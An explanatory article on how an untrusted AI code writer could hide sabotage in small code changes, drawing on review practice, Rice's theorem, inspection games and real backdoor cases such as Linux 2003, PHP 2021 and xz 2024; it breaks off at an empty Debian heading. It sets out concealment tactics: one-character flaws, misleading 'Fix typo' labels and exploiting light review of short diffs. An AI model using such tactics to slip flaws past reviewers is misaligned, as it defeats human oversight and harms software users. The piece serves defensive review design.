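# Small code changes as a hiding place for sabotage by untrusted AI code writers

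## Code changes, review and the appeal of small edits

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the program. Many software projects rely on review to keep out mistakes, and some also rely on it to keep out sabotage. AI systems now write some of the code that reviewers read, and an AI system, like a person, might put a flaw in on purpose. Even a change of a few lines can do serious damage. Engineers have long preferred changes of that size to changes of a few thousand lines, and this preference may lead them to treat a short edit by an AI system as safe.

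### What a reviewer sees

Programmers rarely write a program afresh. They edit the one they have, and a diff is the list of lines that a proposed change adds to and removes from the existing code. Suppose a bank's program contains a rule about withdrawals and someone proposes this:

```
 def may_withdraw(balance, amount):
-    return amount < balance
+    return amount <= balance
```

The top line is unchanged and gives context. The minus sign marks a removed line, and the plus sign marks an added one. The change lets a customer withdraw the full balance, whereas before the amount had to be smaller than the balance. Diff size is the number of lines added and removed, so this change has a size of two, although the author typed only one character.

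A commit is one recorded change in a project's history. According to the glossary of GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code, each commit has its own identifier, which ties the edit to a person and a time. A pull request is a proposed change, made up of one or more commits, that an author submits for review before anyone merges it into the shared program. Companies use different words for much the same thing. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2022) lists "diff" at Facebook, "changelist" (CL) at Google and "patch" in most open-source projects.

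A reviewer mostly reads the diff, which leaves out almost all of the program. Git, which records the changes in most projects, shows three lines of unchanged context around an edit by default, according to Git's *diff-context-options* (2025). The older GNU tool has the same default, and GNU's *Unified Format* adds that the program that applies diffs automatically typically needs at least three lines to work properly. That program uses them to find the right place in a file, but a person judging whether the edit is sound may need far more. GitHub acknowledged this when it added a button that shows more of the surrounding code, announced in GitHub's *Expanding context in diffs* (2013). A reviewer can also open the whole of a changed file. GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* advises examining the changed files one at a time, but the steps it describes don't take the reviewer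 to files outside the change.

In the bank example, whether the edit is safe could depend on the rest of the program. Suppose accounts hold whole dollars and code in another file takes a one-dollar fee after each withdrawal. Under the old rule, a customer with 50 dollars could take out at most 49, which left a dollar for the fee. Under the new rule, the customer can take out all 50, and the fee then pushes the balance to minus one dollar. A reviewer who remembers the fee will spot this quickly, but one who has never seen the fee code will think the edit fixes a small mistake.

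### Accidental and planted flaws

The author of that edit may not have known about the fee either, in which case the defect is an accidental flaw. If the author did know and wanted accounts to go wrong, it is a planted flaw, meaning a defect put in on purpose. Defects that experimenters insert to test reviewers are also planted flaws. A backdoor is a planted flaw that gives someone access or control they should not have, such as the xz backdoor of 2024.

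The two lines are identical whether the flaw is accidental or planted, so a reviewer cannot tell which it is by reading them. Accidental flaws appear wherever people misunderstand something, but someone who plants a flaw chooses the file, the moment, the size of the change and the explanation that goes with it, and can tailor those choices to the reviewer. Figures on accidental flaws therefore cannot be applied to planted ones without further argument.

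Code reviewers ordinarily assume good faith. In its book on software engineering, Google describes the basic check as one engineer confirming that another's code is appropriate and "does what the author claims it does". Reviewers generally defer to the author's choice of approach. Google even ranks catching errors below another benefit of review, keeping the code understandable to colleagues years later. These practices are sensible among colleagues but fit less well with an untrusted code writer, meaning a person or AI system whose intentions the reviewer cannot take for granted.

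An AI system can be called untrusted without anyone having caught it doing harm. Its aims come from training rather than from instructions its developers wrote line by line. The developers then test how it behaves, but those tests are weaker evidence if the system can tell a test from real work. An outsider might also have tampered with the training data or hidden instructions in a document the system reads while working. And one system may write code for thousands of projects, so a bad disposition would appear in many places at once. Calling such a system untrusted is a precaution, like a bank requiring two employees to open the vault. In an AI control experiment, researchers assume that an AI system may be trying to cause harm and measure how well a set of safeguards holds up while the system still does useful work.

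### Why engineers ask for small changes

The preference for small changes is older than AI code writers and has good reasons behind it. The most relevant to safety is that a mistake stands out more when there is less around it. Harold, in *In Praise of Small Pull Requests*, a one-page bulletin for Google engineers, gives the example of a change across 40 files in which a single condition has "true" where it should have "false". Few reviewers would notice the error, but it would be much easier to catch if the condition and its test were the whole change. Public Object (2023), a software engineer's blog, describes the same problem from a reviewer's perspective. Past a certain size, the blogger can no longer connect the purpose of a change to the edits in the code.

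Harold also gives reasons from later in the process. A small change is easier to cover fully with tests. If the program breaks after the merge, a small change leaves fewer places to look and is simpler to undo. SwitchDin's *Small PRs*, a company's adaptation of Google's guidance, explains that a large change is hard to undo because other people have often edited the same files in the meantime, and their work may have to come out as well. Google's *Simplicity*, a chapter on running reliable services, argues that every new or altered line could introduce a defect, so fewer lines mean fewer chances of one. This reasoning applies to accidental flaws, but the total number of lines matters little to a saboteur, who needs only one to go unnoticed.

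Most of this is advice from experienced people, and none of these texts includes measurements. Kudrjavets and his co-authors later tested engineers' popular, long-standing belief that small changes get through review faster. They expected a moderate correlation but found no relationship between the size of a pull request and the time it took to merge in 845,316 pull requests from 100 popular GitHub projects. They found the same in another 401,790 reviews from two other platforms. The result is about speed rather than safety, so it doesn't affect Harold's point about visible mistakes.

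### Two written rules

In *Small CLs*, part of its public guidance for engineers, Google says a change should be self-contained and warns that smallness is "not a simplistic function on line count". It calls 100 lines usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too large, but leaves the decision to the reviewer, who may reject a change for its size alone. The number of files also matters, since 200 lines in one file might be fine but would usually be too much if spread across 50 files.

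SwitchDin's adaptation keeps two details that matter more for untrusted authors than the numbers do. First, a change can be too small. Someone who adds a new function for other code to call should include an example of its use, because otherwise the reviewer cannot see what the function is for. Second, the guidance makes an exception for large changes from an automatic tool "that you trust completely", where the reviewer only confirms that the change is wanted. It relaxes scrutiny there because the author is trusted, and that reason does not apply to an untrusted code writer, however short the edit.

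Linux, the core of an operating system, has a harder limit for its "stable" versions, which receive only fixes. Under the rules in the Linux kernel documentation's *Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases*, a patch for those versions "cannot be bigger than 100 lines, with context". Because context counts, replacing a single line uses up eight lines (one removed, one added, three unchanged above and three below), so a patch has room for about a dozen scattered one-line edits.

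A short Linux patch must still meet all the other requirements. It must be "obviously correct and tested", fix a real bug or add support for a device, and already exist in the main version of Linux in the same or an equivalent form. During a review cycle, a committee has 48 hours to object, and developers then test the accepted patches in a trial release. The maintainers reject all spelling corrections, even though these are among the smallest possible patches. Security fixes can skip the normal review cycle if they come directly from the kernel's own security team, so this exemption also depends on who sent the patch.

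Neither rule settles what "small" means, and practice varies more than the rules do. Earlier studies collected by Kudrjavets and colleagues put the median change at 24 lines at Google, 25 in Apache projects, 32 in Linux and 78 in the Chrome browser, but 263 at the telecoms company Lucent. One reviewer in an interview study set the limit for a small change at 250 lines. Where the median is 24 or 32 lines, letting changes under 100 lines through with little review would exempt at least half of all changes from close scrutiny, and probably many more.

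### From easier to safer

People move from "small changes are easy to review" to "small changes are safe" without noticing. Public Object describes changes of under 100 lines as "low-risk, easy to understand", as though one followed from the other. *Why write small diffs*, an article in the engineer's newsletter Developing.dev, describes its writer's habit of putting "[easy]" in the titles of his shortest changes so that colleagues will pick them up. This label is harmless, even helpful, among people who trust each other, but it also means that the author has told the reviewer how closely to look.

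The idea that an AI code writer's edit is safer the less it changes has some force, particularly because a small edit leaves far fewer places to hide sabotage. Suppose people wrote a program that has run for years without trouble. If the AI system changes three lines, the reviewer can read all three, and everything else is still the work of those people. If it rewrites the whole file, the old track record no longer counts for much. But the idea assumes that a program's behaviour changes roughly in proportion to its text, which the one-character edit to the bank's program already contradicts. There are also formal limits to what any count of lines can rule out.

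The idea also supports two quite different policies. A team could cap the size of AI-written changes and still review every one of them in full, which is close to what the Linux maintainers do with stable patches from outside the kernel's security team. Or it could let short AI-written changes through with a lighter look. The lighter look is size-based review, which covers any rule or habit that gives small changes less scrutiny than large ones. Each policy rests on its own claim:

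- Small changes are easier to check. For the same effort, review has a higher catch rate on them, the catch rate being the share of flawed changes that review stops before they are merged.
- Small changes need less checking. A team can spend less effort on them and still let no more harm through.

Small changes being easier to check does not mean that they need less careful checking. Suppose that reviewers who read carefully stop 80 of every 100 flawed small changes and 50 of every 100 flawed large ones. If the team decides that small changes are easy and only glances at them, while still reading large ones carefully, it might stop just 30 of every 100 flawed small changes. A flaw would then be more likely to get through in a small change than in a large one. Google seems to keep the two ideas separate in practice, since it asks its engineers for small changes and also requires review of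 almost every change "no matter how small".

The second claim could still hold if flawed small changes were rare enough, or did little enough damage, to offset the lighter review, but both conditions would have to be checked against evidence. Accidental flaws may plausibly be rare in small changes, since fewer lines give fewer chances of error. How often flaws are planted depends on the author, and an author who knows that short changes get lighter review has a reason to write short ones, so lighter review could attract the flaws it is worst at stopping.

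## Theory: what a limit on edit size rules out

A concert hall admits people who are at least 18, and the program that scans tickets at its door checks `age >= 18`. Someone deletes the equals sign. The check is now `age > 18`, so the program turns away every 18-year-old and treats everyone else as before. Other tiny edits to the same line have very different effects:

| New version of `age >= 18` | Edit | Who gets the wrong answer |
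|---|---|---|
| `age > 18` | one character deleted | 18-year-olds |
| `age >= 98` | one character replaced | everyone from 18 to 97 |
| `age <= 18` | one character replaced | everyone except 18-year-olds |
| `(age >= 18)` | two characters added | nobody |

Renaming `age` to `customer_age` throughout the program might produce a diff of 200 lines and change nothing that a customer could notice.

People find this hard to get used to because most of the tools they grow up with behave differently. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1988) gave the example of a pencil, which draws a slightly thicker line if the writer presses slightly harder. He warned that changing a single bit of a program (one 0 or 1 in its stored form) can have "the most drastic consequences". A hammer that works on the smallest and largest nails can also be trusted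 with the sizes in between, but a program that passes tests at two extremes may still fail between them. Only a test on an 18-year-old would distinguish `>=` from `>` in the door program, so testing it on a child of 5 and an adult of 60 would miss the change.

Dijkstra also claimed that small changes and small effects would never go together in computing. When someone challenged this, he replied with a short proof, *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable* (1992). Suppose a computer stores a number in ten bits, and flipping any one bit changes the number by at most 1. Ten flips are enough to get from any setting to any other, so no two stored numbers can be more than 10 apart, and the ten bits can hold only the numbers from 0 to 10. Ordinary binary notation can use ten bits for the numbers from 0 to 1,023 only because one of the bits is worth 512. If each flip could change the number by at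 most 1, covering that range would take 1,023 bits. The proof is about stored numbers, but programming languages are compact too, and in compact code changing some symbols has a large effect.

Software tolerates small changes better than Dijkstra's warning might suggest. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, randomly deleted, copied and swapped pieces of code in 22 programs. On average, 36.8% of these edits left the program passing all its tests. For example, if a sorting routine sorts the left half of a list and then the right half, swapping the order of those two steps gives the same result. Some of the edits that passed may have done damage that the tests missed. Even so, the result is some comfort about accidental slips, but less about sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't edit at random.

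### What the surrounding code supplies

Most failures need several conditions to hold at once, and in an existing program many of them already do. Suppose the concert hall's sales page has its own age check, which accepts anyone who is at least 18, and its refund page gives no refunds after the concert. Both rules are sensible, but after the edit to the door program, an 18-year-old can buy a ticket, fail the check at the door and lose the money. This failure depends on the two existing rules and the edit, so the person who made the edit had to supply only one of the three conditions.

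Diff size measures only the code that had to be added or changed to make the sabotage work. A program of 100,000 lines already contains code that reads customers' records, moves money and deletes files, and a small edit can alter when that code runs or for whom. 500 lines of new code that nothing else uses will do nothing until another edit, perhaps of a single line, makes the program run them.

The condition that makes a small edit harmful can also arise after the edit. To check how well tests catch errors, programmers sometimes make mutants, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate change each. In *Latent Mutants*, Sohn, Soremekun and Papadakis (2025) made 131,308 mutants from 13 open-source projects and tracked 10,383 that the tests had missed. Within a year, 364 of these (3.5%) made a test fail, after 104 days on average, as developers changed the code or added tests. Tests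 most often missed shifted boundaries, such as `<` changed to `<=`, the same kind of change as in the age check. Tests ran 37.4% of the boundary mutants without failing, compared with 11.2% of all mutants. Some of the missed mutants may never cause harm, but a small edit that looks harmless to a reviewer today could cause a problem in a few months.

### What Rice's theorem implies for review

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, concerns yes-or-no questions about what a program does. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer the question correctly for every program. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text. A simple procedure can always find out whether a program contains the word "age", or how many lines a diff has. But whether a program ever turns away an 18-year-old is a question about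 behaviour, and so is whether a change is safe.

Keeping the edit small doesn't get around the theorem, as this change shows:

```
 def may_enter(age):
     run_other_program()
-    return age >= 18
+    return age > 18
```

The edit changes the answer for 18-year-olds if the other program finishes, but if that program runs forever, neither version reaches the age check and the edit makes no difference. Determining whether the edit matters therefore requires knowing whether the other program finishes, and no procedure can determine that for every program. The difficulty comes from the line that runs the other program, which the one-character edit doesn't touch.

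The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but a reviewer has only one program to judge and can reject a change that is too hard to understand. An automatic checker can reject everything it cannot prove safe, although it will also reject some good code. Showing that two versions differ can be much easier than showing that they don't. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) describes a method that searches for an input on which two pieces of code behave differently. Finding one, such as the number 18 for the age check, proves that the two differ, but failing to find one doesn't prove that they behave the same.

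How often a reviewer judges particular programs correctly depends on skill, which Rice's theorem doesn't address. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 language models on whether the programs in each of 2,400 pairs always gave the same output. The best model was right 78.0% of the time. In the two hardest categories, the top scores were 62.3% and 68.8%, where guessing would score 50%. These models date from early 2025, and later ones may do far better without contradicting the theorem.

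### Counting the edits that fit under a limit

A size limit restricts which edits an author can make. A token is a single name, number or symbol in a program. Suppose a file has 10,000 tokens and each has 100 plausible substitutes. An author who may replace one token has 10,000 × 100, or one million, possible edits. An author who may replace *k* tokens has C(10,000, *k*) × 100^*k* possible edits, where C(10,000, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* places out of 10,000.

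| Tokens replaced | Possible edits | Bits needed to pick one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | about 20 |
| 2 | about 5.0 × 10^11 | about 39 |
| 3 | about 1.7 × 10^17 | about 57 |

The last column gives the number of yes-or-no choices, or bits, needed to single out one edit, which is also the most information the edit can carry. By the same calculation, 200 lines of new code with ten tokens a line would take about 13,000 bits. A three-token edit can carry far less, so a tight limit keeps out bulky new code. An author who wanted to add, say, a hidden messaging service would have to build it from code already in the program or bring it in from elsewhere. The limit doesn't prevent the second option. Programs rely on libraries, which are packages of code that other people maintain, and a one-line edit that selects a different version of a library can bring in thousands of lines that don't appear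 in the diff.

The limit still leaves many possible edits. If only one in a billion three-token edits did serious harm while looking reasonable, there would be about 170 million such edits, and a saboteur needs only one. Actual limits are also much looser than three tokens. The rule for stable versions of Linux allows about a dozen scattered one-line edits. At ten tokens a line, the new text alone could carry about 800 bits.

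### Who gains when small changes get a lighter look

A saboteur can often keep a planted flaw small because so many small edits are available. For example, a team might review small changes quickly and large ones carefully. The numbers here are invented, and the rates researchers have measured in real projects may be quite different.

| | Small changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted in a year | 6,000 | 4,000 |
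| Accidental flaws | 12 (0.2%) | 40 (1%) |
| Share of flaws that review catches | 50% | 90% |
| Accidental flaws that get through | 6 | 4 |
| Planted flaws expected to get through, out of five | 2.5 | 0.5 |

This team seems to have divided its attention well if we count only accidental flaws, because one small change in a thousand puts a flaw into the program, and so does one large change in a thousand. But an author who plants five flaws can expect 0.5 of them to get through if all five are in large changes, and 2.5 if all five are in small changes. The team can't see this difference in its record, which covers only accidental flaws.

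The saboteur gains from the gap between the two catch rates, not from small changes as such. If the team read small changes carefully and skimmed large ones, the same author would do better with large changes. If review caught 70% of flaws in both, an average of 1.5 of the five would get through whatever the size of the changes. But about 16 accidental flaws would then get through each year, up from 10. A team that trusts all its authors might reasonably keep reviewing small changes more lightly, but that reasoning fails for an untrusted code writer. To close the gap without letting more accidental flaws through, the team would have to spend more time on review.

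Game theorists study this kind of problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who has a reason to break the rules. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), Dresher (1962) and Kuhn (1963) introduced these games with Cold War arms control agreements in mind. Later work applied them to problems such as tax audits and fare evasion.

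The simplest version has one inspector and one person to inspect, and *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains why neither can settle on a fixed plan. If the inspector always inspects, the other person obeys the rules and the inspections are wasted effort. If the inspector then stops, the other person can again gain by breaking the rules. The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably. Suppose breaking the rules brings a gain of 1 if undetected and a loss of 3 if detected. It stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches one in four, because the expected gain (0.75 × 1) then equals the expected loss (0.25 × 3).

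Someone with several ways to break the rules will pick the least guarded one, so the inspector tries to leave no option as an easy choice. If a flaw does the same damage in a small change as in a large one, the two catch rates should be equal. If flaws in large changes do twice the damage, they should get through half as often. A high average catch rate isn't enough. A team that caught 90% of flaws in large changes and 10% in small ones could easily catch more than one in four overall, and an attacker would still gain by planting flaws in small changes.

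What the rule-breaker knows also matters. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes Dresher's game, in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods while the other side keeps count of the visits. A written rule that changes under 100 lines get only a quick look is more useful to a saboteur than any count of visits. The team could make review less predictable by reading a random selection of small changes in full.

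*Recursive Inspection Games* also points out that inspectors may watch a known violator much more closely afterwards. In the invented example, if one discovery led the team to re-read everything by the same author, five flaws in small changes would all escape only about 3% of the time, so the saboteur might prefer to plant just one. A small change would still be the better choice, because the flaw would get through 50% of the time there and 10% of the time in a large change.

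### Distance in text and distance in effect

Researchers who train AI systems to make smaller edits usually measure size by some form of edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. *PAFT* (2026) reports it in characters and also counts changed lines and tokens. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) prefers lines, partly because reviewers read code line by line and partly because replacing `a = b` with `a = c` alters only one token in three but changes the meaning of the whole statement. Counting lines helps a little, but correcting a spelling mistake in a comment also counts as one line.

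The choice of unit for edit size may not matter much. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) ranked four models by a fine-grained edit distance, by changed lines and by changes to the grammatical structure of the code, and got the same order each time. But these are all measures of the text, and the comparison covered only repairs already known to be correct. *PAFT* measures only repairs that pass the tests. Both papers treat a small edit as an added merit of a working repair, not as evidence that the repair works. People do use textual similarity as a substitute for checking whether code works. *Excision Score* (2025) attributes this to the effort that checking takes, since real projects often contain unfinished code that cannot run and has no tests yet.

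Research on low-impact AI aims for systems that do their task and disrupt little else. It tries to measure a system's effects directly, by comparing what happens when the system acts with what would have happened otherwise. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) give the system a score of U = u − μR, where u is success at the task, R is the system's impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. To define R, they propose describing the world with millions or even billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the amount by which switching the system on shifts the probabilities of those facts.

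Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the possibilities an action removes. They compare the situations the system could still bring about after the action with those it could have brought about after doing nothing, and take the average loss. If the system could have reached four situations and can now reach only three of them, the loss is a quarter. A simpler measure, based only on whether the system can undo what it did, gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Their measure also has to account for delayed effects. A vase on a conveyor belt is intact until it reaches the end, so they compare how events would unfold from each starting point. Reviewers have a similar problem with an edit that does nothing until some other code changes.

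Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, looks at abilities. The designers pick a set of side goals, which can be random, and penalise an action according to how much it changes the system's ability to achieve them:

penalty = Σ |Q_i(action) − Q_i(doing nothing)|

Q_i is how well the system could do on side goal *i* afterwards. The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses, whereas relative reachability counts only losses. This matters for backdoors because a measure of losses might miss a backdoor that breaks nothing, even though the backdoor would add to the abilities of an AI system that could use it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have since adapted the approach to AI agents, including agents that edit code.

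Edit distance is the weakest proxy for harm of all these measures, because it leaves out what the program does and where people use it. Changing `>=` to `>` in an age check has the same edit distance in a program for party invitations as in a country's voter register. A measure of effect could, at least in principle, distinguish the two, because turning away 18-year-old voters has far wider consequences than turning away party guests.

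In practice, an edit's effect is much harder to measure than its size. Turner's and Krakovna's teams tested their measures in small simulated grid worlds, where a computer can work out what follows from each move. In Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme, the AI system estimates its own impact, which is little use to a reviewer who doesn't trust it, whereas anyone can count the lines in a diff. One version of the scheme also exempts the content of the system's output so that the system can be useful, though Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this output can still be very dangerous. For an AI code writer, the exempted output would be the code itself, which is what the reviewer is worried about.

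Small effects can also combine. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine two AI systems that each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid. The laser can deflect the asteroid only if it has both coordinates. Armstrong and Levinstein present this as a way to get valuable work out of low-impact systems, but code changes can combine in the same way, so a limit on each change doesn't limit what several changes can do together.

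### Checking a small edit completely

The best argument for size limits is that people can check a small edit exhaustively, and this argument doesn't rely on size as a measure of harm. To check the edited age rule, a reviewer can run the old and new versions on every age from 0 to 120 and compare the answers, which will differ only at 18. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this because there are only 121 cases. A large change usually involves more inputs that interact, and even thirty yes-or-no settings have more than a billion combinations.

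Under a tight limit, a team could try every allowed edit in advance and see which ones its tests miss. The file from the counting example has a million possible one-token edits, which one computer could try in less than 12 days at one second each. Three-token edits would take about five billion years, so this preparation becomes impossible long before the limit reaches 100 lines. But a reviewer only has to check the edit that someone actually submits.

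Even then, the work needed for a complete check depends on more than the diff. The 121 comparisons show that the door program now turns away 18-year-olds, but not that those customers lose their money, because the sales and refund pages are in other files. If 300 other parts of a program use the changed line, a complete check may have to cover all 300. A team that wants to keep complete checks manageable should limit both the number of edited lines and the amount of other code that depends on them. This argument doesn't justify reviewing short changes less carefully, because the team still has to carry out the checks.

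## Case reports: small changes that did serious damage

Whether anyone properly checks a small edit depends on who sees it and what they expect to find. Five cases are well documented in public records. Three were attempts to plant a backdoor in a copy of Linux (2003), the programming language PHP (2021) and the compression software xz (2024). The other two, a 2006 change to Debian and Apple's 2014 "goto fail" bug, were probably accidents, and both went undetected far longer than the three backdoors.

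### Linux, 2003: one equals sign

In November 2003, an intruder added two lines to a copy of the Linux source code. Simplified, they read:

```
+if (unusual_options && (user = 0))
+    result = error;
```

The lines would have made anyone who sent a certain odd request user 0, the administrator, who can do anything on the machine. They look like a check that rejects that request when it comes from the administrator, but such a check would need `==`, which compares two values in C, the language of Linux. The line has `=` instead, which replaces the first value with the second.

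McVoy posted the lines to the Linux developers' mailing list in *BK2CVS problem* (2003), and other developers soon pointed out signs that the change was deliberate. Brian McGroarty believed that programs would not normally combine the two options, so ordinary use would not have triggered the backdoor. Tomas Szepe noticed that an extra pair of parentheses kept the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program) from warning about the single equals sign.

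The intruder added the lines without review. Linux developers kept their master copy in a system called BitKeeper. Every change there came with a pointer to the record of its approval, according to Freedom to Tinker's *the linux backdoor attempt of 2003* (2013). Because some developers disliked BitKeeper, there was a second copy in another system, CVS, and the intruder altered only that one.

Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, said the lines could not have reached a real release, because someone would have read any emailed patch to such a central file, and the people who merged changes through BitKeeper didn't use the CVS copy. McVoy, whose company made BitKeeper, worried that a developer working from the CVS copy might have sent in a patch that included the two lines. More generally, another developer, Theodore Ts'o, thought a subtle patch disguised as a bug fix might get past Torvalds if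 the email seemed to come from a developer he trusted.

By McVoy's account, his company found and removed the lines in less than 24 hours. It automatically compared the CVS copy with the original every night, and the comparison flagged the file. McVoy first told the list that it was "not a big deal". When another developer asked to see the lines, he posted them, and 25 minutes later Chad Kitching suggested that they were a backdoor. McVoy replied that he had missed the single equals sign.

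The comparison only checked whether the copies matched, so it would have flagged two thousand lines as readily as two. Kitching's quick reading is better evidence that small changes are easy to check. But he saw the two lines on their own and knew that nobody had said they wrote them, whereas a reviewer would have seen them presented as a colleague's bug fix. Nobody has identified the intruder, but Debian's *CVE-2003-1161*, an entry in a public list of security flaws, confirms that no release contained the backdoor.

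### PHP, 2021: "Fix typo"

PHP is a programming language that many websites run on. On 28 March 2021, someone pushed two malicious commits to its official source code, as the developer Nikita Popov announced in PHP's *Changes to Git commit workflow* (2021). The harmful part was a single line, according to Packet Storm's *Hackers Backdoor PHP After Breaching Internal Git Server*. It would have let any visitor run code on a website's server by including a particular word in a request. CNCF's *Compromise of PHP's development team self-hosted Git server* explains that the danger extended to every server built from the altered source.

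The attacker put Popov's name on one commit and that of PHP's founder, Rasmus Lerdorf, on the other. Git lets an author enter any name and email address, according to PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates*. The commits went straight to the official server, so nobody had to approve them. Popov first suspected that the attacker had broken into the server itself, but he no longer believed this by early April, according to an update quoted in *PHP's Git Server Compromised* (2021).

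Nikita Popov and a colleague, Levi Morrison, quickly undid the changes. The affected version was not due until the end of the year, and no release contained the backdoor, according to PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net* (2021). The attacker seems to have tried again after the first removal, because the title of the second commit, which Popov linked in his announcement, described it as a revert of a revert.

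The attacker had labelled the change "[skip-ci] Fix typo". By convention, "skip-ci" tells a project's automatic tests to ignore a change, which makes sense for a spelling correction, and "Fix typo" gave reviewers a reason to check less carefully too. PHP.Watch thought the disguise poor, since a typo fix that contains code for running other code would alarm anyone who looked at it. But it might have worked in a project that approved tiny changes based on their titles.

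### xz, 2024: a stray full stop

XZ Utils is a set of free compression programs included in many Linux systems. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to the project. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues presume that the name was a pseudonym (*On the critical path to implant backdoors*, 2024). The original maintainer, Lasse Collin, worked on xz as an unpaid hobby, and an account called Jigar Kumar pressed him about his slow pace. By December 2022, Jia Tan was merging changes without Collin. A team that lets an AI system merge its own code gives it, from the start, a level of access that Jia Tan took more than a year to gain.

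On 26 February 2024, Jia Tan changed how xz decides whether to use Landlock, a sandbox built into Linux. A sandbox limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer, so an attacker who takes over the program gains less. When someone builds xz from source, the build instructions try to compile a very short test program. If it compiles, the computer supports Landlock and xz will use it.

Jia Tan's version of the test program contained a full stop on a line of its own, which C doesn't allow, so the program could never compile. The build instructions treated that failure as a sign that the computer lacked Landlock, and always left the sandbox out. A mailing-list contributor called sjw (2024) noted that this would happen silently unless the person building xz had explicitly required the sandbox. The diff that sjw posted adds 22 lines to the affected build file and removes three.

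The commit message, which Loganaden Velvindron (2024) posted to the same list, gave a sensible reason for the change. The old instructions checked only for a file describing Landlock, and a computer could have that file without the functions that make Landlock work. Except for the full stop, trying to compile a test program was an improvement.

Jia Tan could merge the change alone. It lasted 33 days and was released in version 5.6.1, but it probably did little harm. The flaw worked only with one of xz's two sets of build instructions, and sjw knew of no Linux distribution that was using that set.

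People found the full stop only after the main xz backdoor became public on 29 March, when they began going through everything Jia Tan had written. Collin repaired the test the next day. In a social media discussion started by Dave Anderson, a reader called David Andersen admitted that he had missed the full stop when he looked at the diff, although he was "primed to look for something evil". He is only one reader, and others did find it. But he already knew that the author was malicious, which a reviewer normally would not, and the diff was short enough to read in a minute or two.

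The full stop also shows that a flaw can be much smaller than the diff that contains it. A commit that added only a full stop would have looked strange, but 22 lines of plausible code hid it. This supports Harold's advice to keep changes as small as possible. But a diff of 25 lines is still small, and a team that skims everything under 100 lines would have skimmed this one. Anderson also noted that Jia Tan had made the commit at an unusual time of day for that account, a clue that nobody could have found in the changed lines.

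### xz, 2024: the main backdoor

The main backdoor was much larger, and Jia Tan split it between two places. Most of it was in files supposedly used for testing. A compression program needs sample files, including damaged ones, to check that it handles them properly, so new files full of unreadable data attracted no attention. These were binary files, which aren't made of lines of text. Git's ordinary diff shows only that such a file has changed, so a reviewer has no lines to read or count.

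The code that activated the backdoor was in an altered build file, which was included in the release archives but missing from the public repository. Projects often publish each new version as a release archive, a bundle of files that Linux distributions download and build from. In *xz backdoor* (2024), published under his username Larhzu, Collin wrote that Jia Tan made and signed the archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Collin explains that the test files were harmless without the altered build file. Someone who read every diff in the repository would therefore never have seen the whole backdoor. Reproducible builds, which let outsiders rebuild a program and compare the results, partly address this kind of mismatch between archive and repository.

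Even the altered build file differed little from the original, which came from another free software project. The comparison that sjw posted shows 28 lines added and one removed. It would have counted as a small change if someone had submitted it for review.

The backdoor targeted SSH, the standard way to log in to a server remotely. According to Lins and colleagues, an attacker with a particular secret key could run commands on an affected server without logging in.

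One step in preparing the backdoor did go through review. Google's OSS-Fuzz service feeds open-source programs unusual inputs to expose errors. Jia Tan asked Google to stop testing xz with a certain feature switched on, and the backdoor later relied on that feature. A bot labelled the request ready to merge because it came from an xz maintainer, and Google soon approved it. The request removed a check but contained no malicious code, and its approval depended mostly on who was asking. A Google engineer later explained that developers decide for themselves which parts of their projects the service tests.

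Version 5.6.0 came out in late February 2024, so the backdoor was in circulation for about five weeks. CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* lists Fedora, Debian, Kali Linux, openSUSE and Arch Linux among the systems that distributed it. Most of them had put it only in early test versions by the time Andres Freund reported it.

Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, described how he found the backdoor. Over several weeks he had noticed that SSH logins were using a lot of processor time and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting errors. In his example, a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. He first thought that only Debian's copy was affected, then traced the problem to xz itself. Freund stressed that he was not a security researcher. The finished program's behavior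 exposed the backdoor, which nobody had found by reading code.

### An earlier edit to libarchive

In November 2021, the Jia Tan account had already submitted a change to another project, under the username JiaT75. The project was libarchive, a library for reading and writing archive files, and the change replaced the text-printing function `safe_fprintf` with the less secure `fprintf`. In this case someone else reviewed, approved and merged the change. It attracted suspicion only later, according to Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor*.

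Lins and colleagues call the edit the account's first suspicious commit but could not tell whether it was related to the xz backdoor. It may have been a test of what reviewers would accept, a real weakness meant for later use, or an ordinary poor choice by someone who was then building a reputation. The edit would look the same in all three cases. If it was sabotage, it is the only known example here of a reviewer with no stake in the attack reading a small harmful edit and accepting it.

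### Debian, 2006: two lines that looked alike

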